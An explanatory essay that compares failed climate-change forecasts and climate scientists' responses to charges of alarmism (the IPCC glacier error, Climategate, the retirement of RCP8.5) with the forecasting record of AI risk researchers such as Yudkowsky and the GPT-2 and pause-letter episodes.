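Some scientists made forecasts similar to Gore's. Jay Zwally, an ice scientist at NASA, had said in 2008 that the Arctic could be essentially ice-free in "five to less than 10 years", and Hansen gave a similar range that June, which the Institute also lists. In 2013 Peter Wadhams, a sea ice researcher at Cambridge, still expected an ice-free Arctic by 2015. Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center thought Gore's date possible but unlikely and said his centre was sticking with 2030.

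All the early dates for an ice-free Arctic were wrong. Researchers usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The lowest summer on record, in 2012, left about 3.4 million. In September 2026 the minimum was 4.6 million, according to NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026). Gore and the scientists who gave short dates spoke soon after a record low in 2007 and seem to have treated a sudden drop as the new rate of decline. *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026), by the climate specialist Thoman, finds no significant trend since 2007. NASA's scientists attribute the pause in decline partly to cloudier summers.

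Blaze Media's *'GOOD RIDDANCE'* (2026), which celebrates climate scientists' retirement of a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5, is right to list Gore's remark among the failures and to report that the decline in Arctic sea ice has slowed. It omits that, by Thoman's estimate, the typical summer minimum is now 34% below its early-1980s average, and that the 20 lowest minimums on record all came in the past 20 years. Scientists still project an essentially ice-free summer at least once before mid-century, according to NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Shrinks to Its 2026 Minimum* (2026). Even Serreze's cautious date may prove too early, since more than three quarters of the ice left in 2026 would have to melt by 2030.

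### Cities and countries under water

The Institute's three entries on rising seas all look worse as headlines than in the original. In 1988 Agence France-Presse reported that the sea could cover the Maldives completely within 30 years. Hussein Shihab, the country's director of environmental affairs, had said only that a rise of 20 to 30 centimetres over 20 to 40 years could be catastrophic for most of the islands. The sea has risen by a little over 10 centimetres since then and the islands are still there, so the official was also wrong, though by less than the newspapers.

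The entry about nations that rising seas would "obliterate" by 2000 comes from a 1989 Associated Press interview with Noel Brown, an official of the UN Environment Programme. Brown said whole nations could disappear if governments did not reverse the warming trend by 2000. The year was his deadline for action, and he gave no date for the flooding.

In 2001 the writer Bob Reiss told *Salon* that he had asked Hansen in the late 1980s what the view from Hansen's Manhattan office would look like in 20 years. According to Reiss, Hansen said New York's West Side Highway would be under water. Reiss later said he had misremembered the question, which was about 40 years and a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 40 years end in about 2028, and carbon dioxide is only about 50% above its pre-industrial level. The highway is dry, and even the corrected forecast looks like a bad guess. But Hansen was answering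 a writer's question in conversation, and his team never published it as a finding.

The published projections of sea level from that period were much better. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist et al., 2025) compared the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with satellite measurements. The middle projection was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and satellites measured about 9. The projection was therefore slightly too low, whereas critics complain of alarmism. As with the temperature models of the 1970s, some errors partly cancelled out. The IPCC underestimated the contribution from melting ice by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by roughly 1.

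### Deadlines, scenarios and remarks to reporters

Several other entries on the list aren't forecasts in the ordinary sense.

| Entry | Who said it | Kind of statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss a "great peril to life" (1974) | Press report of new research | Warning of future harm | Governments phased out CFCs |
| Children "won't know what snow is" (2000) | David Viner, British climate scientist | Remark to a reporter | Heavy snow covered Britain in 2010 |
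| Siberian climate in Britain by 2020 (2004) | Consultants writing for the Pentagon | Extreme scenario | Britain stayed mild |
| Eight years to save the planet (2009) | Prince Charles | Deadline for action | The deadline passed |
| 50 days to avert catastrophe (2009) | Gordon Brown, British prime minister | Deadline for treaty talks | The talks produced a weak accord |
| 500 days before "climate chaos" (2014) | Laurent Fabius, French foreign minister | Deadline for treaty talks | Countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 |

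Viner's remark was a forecast, and it was wrong. The consultants' report on Britain was meant to describe an extreme case for military planners, but the newspaper presented it as a secret prediction. Ozone depletion belongs with the averted harms. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn’t the First Earth Day’s Predictions Come True?* similarly distinguishes the 1970 forecasts that rested on faulty logic from those that failed because people acted on them.

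The deadlines are harder to judge. If someone says a smoker has five years left to quit before the damage becomes permanent, the smoker's good health in year six neither disproves nor supports the warning. Prince Charles made the problem worse by replacing expired deadlines with new ones.

### The forecasts of catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. According to the university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all were wrong.

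This is strong evidence against the people who made the 48 forecasts, but much weaker evidence about how often warnings of catastrophe are right, because, as Rode points out, nobody can observe a truly apocalyptic forecast coming true.

Forecasts from before 2000 placed the catastrophe 22 years ahead on average, and later ones placed it 21 years ahead. Fischbeck compares this apparent postponement to the boy who cried wolf. But only 11 of the 79 forecasts date from before 2000, and the averages combine many different people, so they can't show that most forecasters moved their dates. A date about 20 years away also appeals to anyone who wants to sound urgent without facing an early test.

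About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned it in 81% of their forecasts, and everyone else in less than half of theirs. The forecasts that sounded certain also had more search results online, so the public was more likely to come across them. These percentages imply that scientists made at least 18 or so of the 79 forecasts. Defenders therefore can't attribute all of them to non-scientists, though critics are still wrong to treat them as the scientific consensus. Some errors also got into official reports, such as the IPCC's 2007 claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

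Fischbeck attributes much of the trouble to the leap from predicting a climate event to predicting its consequences. Once modellers know the emissions, they can use physics to estimate temperature. Whether a warmer or higher sea ruins a city also depends on what people build, move and pay for over several decades, and nobody has equations for that. Forecasts of extinction from AI are even further from known physics, because they depend on claims about how capable AI will become, what it will do, and whether people can stop it. Climate scientists earned some trust through temperature forecasts, which the public could check year by year. Rode advises starting with small, short-term predictions of this kind, and AI risk researchers could do the same.

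## How climate scientists answered the charge of alarmism

Critics list missed climate forecasts to argue that the people who warn about climate change exaggerate. Climate scientists have faced that accusation for much longer than AI risk researchers have. They have responded by correcting errors, opening their files to investigators, arguing that they err towards caution, criticising exaggerators on their own side, publishing quick rebuttals and going to court.

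### How common the charge was

*Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (Coan, Boussalis and colleagues, 2021) analysed 255,449 documents about climate that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. It sorted their contrarian arguments into five categories: global warming isn't happening, people aren't causing it, it won't be bad, the solutions won't work, and climate science or the climate movement can't be trusted. Volunteers labelled a sample of paragraphs, and a program trained on their labels then classified about 4.6 million paragraphs, of which about 515,000 (11%) made a contrarian claim.

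The charge of alarmism belongs to the fifth category, which was always the largest in the blogs. In the think tanks, the category was about level with attacks on climate solutions until 2008 and ranked second after that. The think tanks mostly accused scientists and activists of being alarmist or biased, while the blogs attacked the science itself about as often as they made that accusation. The three categories that deny or play down warming were the smallest, so a scientist prepared only to defend the temperature record was not ready for the most common criticisms.

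These accusations became more common from 2005 and first peaked in 2006 and 2007, around the time of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Through 2020, they were most common in late 2009 and early 2010, after someone published climate scientists' private emails. A later version of the program, described on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian claims, sorted five million tweets about climate from 2022. Over half of the contrarian claims it found attacked climate scientists, activists or other people in the debate.

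The corpus contains only contrarian sources, so it shows what critics argued, not how often the public heard it. In tests, the program found 61% of the paragraphs that accused the movement of alarmism or corruption, and 78% of the paragraphs it flagged did make that accusation. If these rates held for the whole corpus, the true number of such paragraphs was more than a quarter higher than the count. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website founded by John Cook, one of the paper's four authors, supplied the labels. They recorded whether a paragraph made a claim, not whether the claim was true, so the count also includes blog paragraphs that correctly called a bad forecast alarmist.

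### Correcting the glacier date

The IPCC's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner if the earth kept warming at its current rate. This was physically absurd, because many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick, and one that is 200 metres thick and thins by a metre a year will last two centuries. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine interview with an Indian glaciologist. Reviewers questioned the passage in draft, but it stayed in.

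In November 2009 the Indian government published a paper that disputed the claim, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC's leaders admitted that the date was poorly substantiated and said they regretted it. Pachauri and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

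In its August 2010 report, the Council judged the process successful overall but found real faults. Some authors had expressed high confidence in statements that were too vague to test or had little evidence behind them. Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors, a policy on conflicts of interest, and stricter guidance on when authors may attach a probability to a finding. The Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL separately checked the 2007 report's conclusions about regional impacts. It found nothing that undermined them, though it thought the summaries dwelt on the harmful effects. PBL also admitted that it had caused one of the report's errors by telling the IPCC that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26%.

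This seems to have fixed the problem, since nobody has found an error as embarrassing in the IPCC's two later rounds of reports, which went through the stricter procedures. It did much less to answer critics, who still cite 2035 as proof of alarmism. Pachauri's first response made things worse, because the admission then looked as if his opponents had forced it out of him.

### Climategate and its inquiries

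In November 2009, a few weeks before the Copenhagen climate conference, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which helps compile one of the main global temperature records. The intruder, whom the police never identified, posted more than 1,000 emails online. Critics called the affair Climategate and most often quoted a 1999 message in which Phil Jones, later the unit's director, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

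The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements that stop following thermometer readings after about 1960. Temperatures weren't declining in 1999. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring values with thermometer readings in a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization publication.

At least half a dozen bodies investigated, including a House of Commons committee, a scientific panel under the geologist Lord Oxburgh, and a longer review under Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. In the United States, Pennsylvania State University and the inspector general of the National Science Foundation examined the conduct of Michael Mann, whose method Jones had mentioned. None found that anyone had faked data.

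Russell's review said it did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty. But it found that they had consistently failed to be open with people who asked for data, and called Jones's graph misleading because the caption didn't explain the splice. Britain's information regulator said the university had mishandled a freedom of information request, though too much time had passed for a prosecution.

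Critics called the inquiries a whitewash, and some of their complaints were fair. The university set up and paid for both the Oxburgh and Russell reviews. Oxburgh's report was about five pages long, and he had business interests in renewable energy. Russell told MPs that he had not asked Jones whether he had deleted emails to avoid disclosure, because that would have meant asking him to admit to a crime.

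The most convincing part of Russell's review was a test that others could repeat. His team downloaded raw weather station data from public sources, wrote a program in less than two days, and got a temperature curve much like the unit's. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had publicly condemned the hidden decline, then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. His Berkeley Earth project, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, combined records from tens of thousands of stations and in 2011 reported the same warming over land. Muller announced that he had changed his mind. The blogger Anthony Watts, who had promised to accept whatever result Muller got, rejected it.

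By Coan and colleagues' count, attacks on the climate movement fell after early 2010 but remained a central theme of the think tanks. Newspapers had largely dropped the story within days, and as a result much of the public heard the accusation but not the inquiries' conclusions.

### The claim that scientists err towards caution

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate their findings, not exaggerate them as critics claimed. They wrote that scientists value restraint and distrust anything that sounds emotional, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic finding than for a mild one. One of their examples is the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow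 of the ice sheets, because models could not yet simulate it.

The record only partly supports the argument by Brysse and her colleagues that climate scientists tend to make cautious predictions. The temperature projections that Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested were too warm about as often as too cool. The IPCC's mid-1990s sea level projection was slightly low, but scientists who expected an ice-free Arctic by the mid-2010s greatly overestimated how fast the ice would melt. The argument holds up best for reports that many authors and governments have to agree on, and poorly for individual scientists talking to reporters. Brysse and her colleagues also picked their own examples, a weakness their argument shares with critics' lists of failed predictions.

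Two years later Oreskes, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and three others argued in *Seepage* that repeated attacks had made scientists soften their language. Their main example is the supposed pause in global warming. In the years after 1998, which was exceptionally hot, contrarians said that warming had stopped. Scientists then began to write about a "pause" or "hiatus" themselves, although the record contained earlier periods of slow warming that nobody had treated as a puzzle.

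Lewandowsky and his colleagues suggest three reasons. Scientists who know the stereotype of the alarmist scientist may take care not to confirm it. They may think contrarian opinions are more widespread than they are. They may also think the public is more easily swayed than scientists and so needs an answer in the contrarians' own terms.

In 2016 John Fyfe and ten co-authors, including Mann, disputed the example, arguing in *Nature Climate Change* that warming really had slowed in the early 2000s and that the slowdown was worth explaining. Lewandowsky's group inferred a motive from scientists' vocabulary and did not test it directly, for instance by comparing researchers who had been attacked often with those who hadn't. The harm they describe is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If Jacob Coxon is right that AI executives tone down their fears for the press, something similar may happen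 in AI, though executives also have shareholders to reassure.

### Criticising one's own side

In July 2017 *New York* magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described what warming might do if things went very badly. Mann had spent years fighting contrarians, but he objected within days that the article overstated the evidence, for example on methane from thawing permafrost. He, Susan Joy Hassol and Tom Toles then wrote in the *Washington Post* that doomsday scenarios do as much harm as denial, because people who think it is too late won't act either. More than a dozen scientists reviewed the article for Climate Feedback, a website where researchers grade press coverage, and rated its credibility low.

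Wallace-Wells published an annotated version with his sources. Matthew Burgess, an environmental economist at the University of Wyoming, praises Wallace-Wells's later work in *Thank you for your attention to this (RCP8.5) matter*, published by Guided Civic Revival. Burgess credits him as one of the first journalists to report that researchers were losing confidence in their most extreme emissions scenario. The scientists' criticism may have influenced that reporting, though he could have come to it on his own.

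Mann's critics gave him little credit for challenging Wallace-Wells's 2017 article and went on calling him an alarmist. But readers can see from the episode that climate scientists have spoken up about exaggeration. AI risk researchers can't respond this way as easily when nobody knows who is exaggerating. Mann could compare the article with published research on permafrost, but a researcher who thinks the risk from AI is 10% can't show in the same way that a colleague who says 90% is wrong.

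### Rebuttals and a lawsuit

Gavin Schmidt, Mann and several colleagues founded RealClimate in 2004 so that scientists could answer misleading stories within hours or days. Skeptical Science followed in 2007 with a numbered list of climate myths and replies to them.

The evidence that rebuttal works comes mostly from experiments. In one that Coan and colleagues cite, Sander van der Linden and others told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, which raised participants' estimate of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a petition that claimed tens of thousands of scientists dissented erased the gain. The researchers also tested what psychologists call inoculation, which means warning people about misleading claims before they see them. A general warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the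 gain, and adding an explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

The experiment measured beliefs only minutes later. People can use this kind of warning whether or not they are right. A newsletter writer who warns readers to expect scare stories from doomers uses the same technique.

Mann also brought a defamation suit against two critics and the organisations that published them. In July 2012 Rand Simberg wrote on a blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute that Mann had molested data, and compared him with Jerry Sandusky, a football coach at the same university who had just been convicted of abusing children. Mark Steyn quoted this on *National Review*'s website and called Mann's best-known graph, the "hockey stick" showing a thousand years of temperatures, fraudulent.

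The case took more than eleven years to reach a jury. The judge dismissed the claims against the two organisations in 2021. In February 2024 the jury found that Simberg and Steyn had defamed Mann and awarded him $1 in damages from each, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. In early 2025 the judge cut the $1 million to $5,000, ordered Mann to pay about $530,000 of *National Review*'s legal costs, and sanctioned him and his lawyers for giving the jury misleading figures about grants he had lost.

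Mann convinced a jury that the accusation was false, but the verdict came twelve years after the accusation, and the sanctions gave his critics something new to accuse him of. A lawsuit also works only against a false statement of fact. Steyn had called a graph fraudulent, but calling someone a doomer or an alarmist is an opinion, which American courts generally protect.

### What RCP8.5 assumed

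The most recent test came in May 2026, over RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario whose retirement Blaze Media had celebrated. In 2007 researchers chose four emissions pathways for climate modellers to share. They described the pathways in 2011 and named each after the radiative forcing it would reach in 2100, which for RCP8.5 is 8.5 watts per square metre.

Researchers first chose the level of extra heating for the RCP8.5 scenario, 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, and other modellers then worked out assumptions about energy and population that would produce it. Under those assumptions, governments adopt no climate policy, the population grows fast, and annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100. People burn about five times as much coal and turn some of it into liquid fuel when oil runs short. The IPCC's 2013 report put the resulting warming at about 4.3 °C by the last two decades of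 the century.

RCP8.5 had higher emissions than about 90% of the no-policy scenarios that researchers had published by then. That doesn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening, because modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are.

The scenario's heavy coal use looked less strange in 2011 than it does now. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) note in *Factcheck*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%. But in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi of the University of British Columbia argued that the scenario needed more coal than anyone could expect to mine. In *Why the Worst Worst-Case Climate Scenario is Going Away (too Slowly)*, Revkin (2026) quotes their description of the scenario as "exceptionally unlikely".

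Some scientists defended RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), pointed out that the scenario's total emissions up to then were within 1% of the real total. This didn't answer Ritchie's objection, which was about how much coal the scenario assumed people would burn later in the century. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. The same year Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that it was still "100% accurate" to call RCP8.5 a business-as-usual pathway.

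### The April paper and the president's post

Every few years a group of climate modellers replaces the shared scenarios. On 7 April 2026 Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues proposed seven new ones in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They wrote that the highest emissions in the old set "have become implausible", because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies, and recent emissions had grown more slowly. They also said that many of the old low-emissions pathways no longer matched reality. The new lowest pathway warms the planet by about 1.7 °C before temperatures fall again, so none of the new scenarios stays below 1.5 °C. They acknowledged that plausibility is a subjective judgment.

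On 16 May President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" and wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He apparently meant the IPCC, which had neither created the scenario nor written the paper. The paper didn't say the scenario had been wrong, and Trump didn't mention the loss of the low pathways.

Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026) rebutted the post two days after it appeared, and Carbon Brief's article followed a day later. FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* noted that Trump's officials had already dismissed a 2018 climate assessment for relying on the most extreme scenario, although it had used several. When FactCheck.org asked the White House for an explanation, a spokeswoman replied that the president "continues to be 'Right! Right! Right!'" The fact-checks gave journalists an accurate account, but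 nobody seems to have measured whether they reached the people who had seen the post.

### What each side conceded

Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University and PBL, who led the work on both the old scenarios and the new ones, told The New Republic that the change "doesn't mean that RCP8.5 was wrong". He told FactCheck.org that planning for a bad outcome isn't a mistake just because the outcome doesn't happen. He compared the scenarios with estimates of when a driver will arrive. Someone setting out on a long trip should allow for a traffic jam, and the range of possible arrival times narrows as the trip goes on. He also conceded to Carbon Brief that papers had been wrong to describe RCP8.5 as business as usual and that it had never been a likely outcome.

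Van Vuuren's defence covers the scenario as a what-if, but not the people who treated it as a forecast. In *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026), Gavin Schmidt called it bad faith to present a routine update of the scenarios as a huge policy shift, but he acknowledged that banks and consultants had used such scenarios as real predictions, and that people planning for climate change had often treated one pathway as the most likely. He thought a decade was far too long to take to update the scenarios and blamed a lack of funding.

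In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster conceded the most. They blamed poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. They said that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, though they still think a doubling was possible then.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute and a longtime critic of the RCP8.5 emissions scenario, says it was implausible from the day it was written. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares those who credit climate policy to a father whose son grows a foot in four years. The father calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, feeds him well, and takes credit when he stops at six foot two. Pielke argues that the coal assumption settles the matter, because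 the scenario needed five times the world's proven reserves. The scenario also assumed that solar power would improve much more slowly than it had over the previous decades. He says he understands scientists' need to save face but thinks they will repeat the mistake if they misdescribe it.

Pielke concedes that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses and that Trump "didn't get everything right". Burgess agrees that RCP8.5 was always implausible and also uses the phrase "save face", but he is more generous. He accepts that technology and policy did lower emissions, thinks most of the misuse was innocent, and calls the IPCC's reports on the physical science solid. He says the fisheries researchers he spoke to hadn't realised there was a problem and told him they would use scenarios better in future.

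Ritchie is harder to group with them. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), he and Pielke accused the field of failing to correct itself. But in 2019 he and Hausfather had written that the more moderate outlook of about 3 °C partly reflected the world's progress in cutting carbon.

Pielke has the stronger argument about coal. RCP8.5 required five times as much coal as there was in reserves. That needed a strong justification, but the scenario's builders simply assumed the coal would be there. The reserves test isn't quite as decisive as he says, since reserves are only what miners can extract at current prices, and van Vuuren's new high scenario also exceeds them. Most of the scientists who talked to reporters disagree with him. Nine of the ten the Associated Press interviewed thought RCP8.5 had been unlikely but plausible when it came out.

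If the world was never heading for RCP8.5, nobody can claim the whole difference between it and today's outlook as a success. *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* (Cockerill, 2026) quotes Andrew King, who co-wrote the April paper, as saying that efforts on climate change had "averted the worst climate future once thought possible". Hausfather, Peters and Forster are more careful. They compare the average no-policy scenario, which leads to about 3.5 °C by 2100, with about 2.8 °C under current policies. That gives progress of about 0.7 °C, compared with 1.7 °C when measured from RCP8.5. They say it is impossible to determine precisely how much progress the world has made, and even their smaller figure depends on which scenarios people happened to publish.

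The new scenarios have changed again since April. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares fossil fuel emissions in the placeholder versions with those in the final July versions.

| Scenario | CO₂ from fossil fuels to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Estimated warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5 | 7,380 | 4.4 °C |
| New high scenario, April | 4,349 | 3.3 °C |
| New high scenario, July | 3,438 | 3.4 °C |
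| New medium scenario (current policies), April | 3,098 | 2.8 °C |
| New medium scenario (current policies), July | 2,528 | 3.0 °C |

The July versions include about a fifth less carbon dioxide but project no less warming, presumably because the temperature also depends on other gases and on the simple climate model used for these preliminary estimates. Pielke expects scientists to face political pressure to find reasons for more warming than the emissions suggest. The results of such pressure would be hard to distinguish from ordinary research, and he acknowledges that higher estimates may be justified.

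Hausfather, Peters and Forster also say that the damage in the old projections remains "very much in play", because the climate may be more sensitive than expected and each degree of warming now looks more harmful than it did. Burgess calls the claim that impacts are the same in lower scenarios simply false. On likelihood, the calculation by Hausfather, Peters and Forster supports him. They put the chance of 4 °C or more by 2100 at about 2% under the medium scenario, whereas the central estimate under RCP8.5 was above 4 °C. A 2% chance of something that bad is still worth planning for, but many papers made it sound more likely than that.

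Critics used these admissions against climate science. The Post Millennial, a right-wing news site, quoted the three authors' admission that the world was probably never heading for a tripling of emissions and added its own emphasis. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* used the scenario's retirement to attack tens of thousands of studies and the regulations that drew on them. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, told The New Republic that she fears opponents will try to discredit every paper that used the scenario. A 2025 executive order had already cited the scenario as an example of misleading science.

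According to Burgess, a few scientists refuse to admit that RCP8.5 was overused because they don't want to give the Trump administration ammunition. These scientists were right that opponents would use the admission, but the delay made it more useful to those opponents. If the field had stopped using the scenario as a baseline soon after Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their objection in 2017, the president would have had little to celebrate in 2026.

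### What AI risk researchers could copy

An AI risk researcher who gave a date that has passed can, without an institution's help, say so, explain what was wrong with the reasoning, and leave the old forecast where people can find it. Pachauri's two months of denial show why it is better to do this before an opponent demands it. But the IPCC could also change its procedures for everyone who writes for it, and no organization can do that for people who publish their warnings in books and on X. The field's closest equivalent to the IPCC is the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review by a large group of experts, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. It lacks the IPCC's decades of practice, and governments don't approve its summary line by line as they do the IPCC's.

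People who write AI scenarios could also learn from the RCP8.5 episode. They can state on the first page whether a scenario is a forecast, a middle case or an extreme one, correct the first journalist who gets this wrong, and set a date for replacing the scenario. If the disaster in an extreme scenario doesn't happen, they shouldn't credit AI safety work with the whole difference between the scenario and the outcome. The fair comparison is between the outcome and what people considered likely beforehand, so somebody has to write that down now.

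Inquiries helped climate scientists most when outsiders could redo the work. Russell's team needed two days and public weather data, and Muller could start from scratch without asking Jones for anything. Much of the evidence about the most capable AI systems belongs to the companies that build them, and an outside team can't rebuild a private model to check what its developers report. An inquiry into an AI company's warnings would therefore depend on the company's cooperation, as critics said the university's own reviews depended on the university's. Companies could make outside checks possible by giving independent researchers access to their models and records.

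Of the climate scientists' answers, the claim that their estimates err on the side of caution is the hardest for AI risk researchers to copy. Brysse and her colleagues could compare old projections with later measurements from thermometers, tide gauges and satellites. Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have no such record, so a researcher who calls them conservative is asking the public for trust, and people cite alarmism as a reason to withhold it.

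## The forecasting record of AI risk researchers

AI risk researchers have made many checkable claims apart from their estimates of the chance of extinction. Critics have begun to collect the forecasts that failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, starts its list in 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39. The site marks each forecast as falsified or still open and has no category for forecasts that came true. Most of its early entries come from pioneers such as Simon and Marvin Minsky, who expected AI to succeed and weren't warning anyone. I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, is a closer predecessor of today's AI risk researchers. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and he argued that such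 a machine would then design better ones.

Critics cite four kinds of statement against AI risk researchers and often judge them all as forecasts with a date, though each kind can be wrong in a different way.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast of capability | AI will outperform the best programmers by 2027 | The date passes and AI can't do it |
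| Dated forecast of harm | There is a 20% chance of disaster within a year | Over many such forecasts, far fewer disasters than the percentages imply |
| Conditional claim | If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | Somebody builds it and people stay in control |
| Warning about a release | This model will help people to mass-produce fake news | The model comes out and people don't use it that way |

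### The dates Yudkowsky gave

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, published the best critical review of Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, in June 2022. Yudkowsky had by then begun to say that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel agreed that the risk deserved extremely serious attention, but he objected to people adopting Yudkowsky's estimate just because it was Yudkowsky's.

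Two of the predictions Garfinkel cites were clearly wrong. In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to destroy the world with it unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

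A third example is harder to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team that would find a few deep insights and build "a brain in a box in a basement", which would then rewrite its own code. When Hanson pressed him, he said the economy might plausibly grow by a factor of a hundred billion billion in not much more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and so far they have. Garfinkel calls Yudkowsky's forecast overconfident and very likely to fail. By late 2026 one part of it looked better, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, but this was happening inside large companies with enormous data centres rather than in a small team.

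Yudkowsky's defenders point out that he was about 20 when he made his nanotechnology forecast and that he has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answers that the old forecast closely resembles the current one, since in both Yudkowsky gives a very high chance of near-term doom from a new technology. He adds that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes is mostly about why he took so long to worry about alignment, and doesn't address his overconfidence.

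Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and later regretted not explaining how he had found them. He had formed an impression from old mailing lists and essays, then used the cases that came to mind first. He also said he might drop one of the six, about an argument from utility theory, after other researchers offered a more charitable reading of it. Another researcher replied that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim, and that for someone opening up a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are different skills, which seems right. Yudkowsky's failed predictions are a good reason to discount his near-certainty, but they have little bearing on Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%".

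Critics also attribute to Yudkowsky a remark that children born in 2022 might not live to start school. Those children turn five in 2027, so it is too early to judge the remark, and their starting school wouldn't disprove a claim that they "might not". His 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan is easier to judge. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Purely as a bet, this makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom by then at about 50% or more, though Yudkowsky joked that he hoped Caplan's long winning streak would save the world.

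### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a small version and held back the largest, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. Headlines turned this into a claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

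OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. The delayed release of the full model doesn't explain why no wave of machine-written propaganda followed, because two graduate students rebuilt the model and put it online in August 2019. But OpenAI warned of ordinary misuse and never said that GPT-2 might kill anyone. It also called the delay an experiment and said the decision might prove wrong. Cheap machine-written spam did appear a few years later, with better models.

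In its March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter's best-known passage is a series of questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter gives no date or probability for a disaster. Gary Marcus signed it although he doesn't believe AI will kill everyone, so a signature was not a forecast of extinction.

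No company paused, stronger models came out, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't refute anything in the letter, but demanding an emergency stop implies that the danger is close. The Future Society, a non-profit, made a similar mistake in a 2023 report. It treated models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations as potential existential risks and proposed strict controls on them, although by one estimate Meta had already published a model above that threshold.

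Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said at a December 2024 round table that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that don't end the world. One defender responded by asking Twitter users for a specific prediction of AI doom that had since proved false, and received none that qualified. The search was weak, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the defender's followers agreed with her. Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts come close to qualifying, but one was about nanotechnology and the other about when AI would arrive. The defender seems to be right that no prominent AI risk researcher has confidently predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has since passed.

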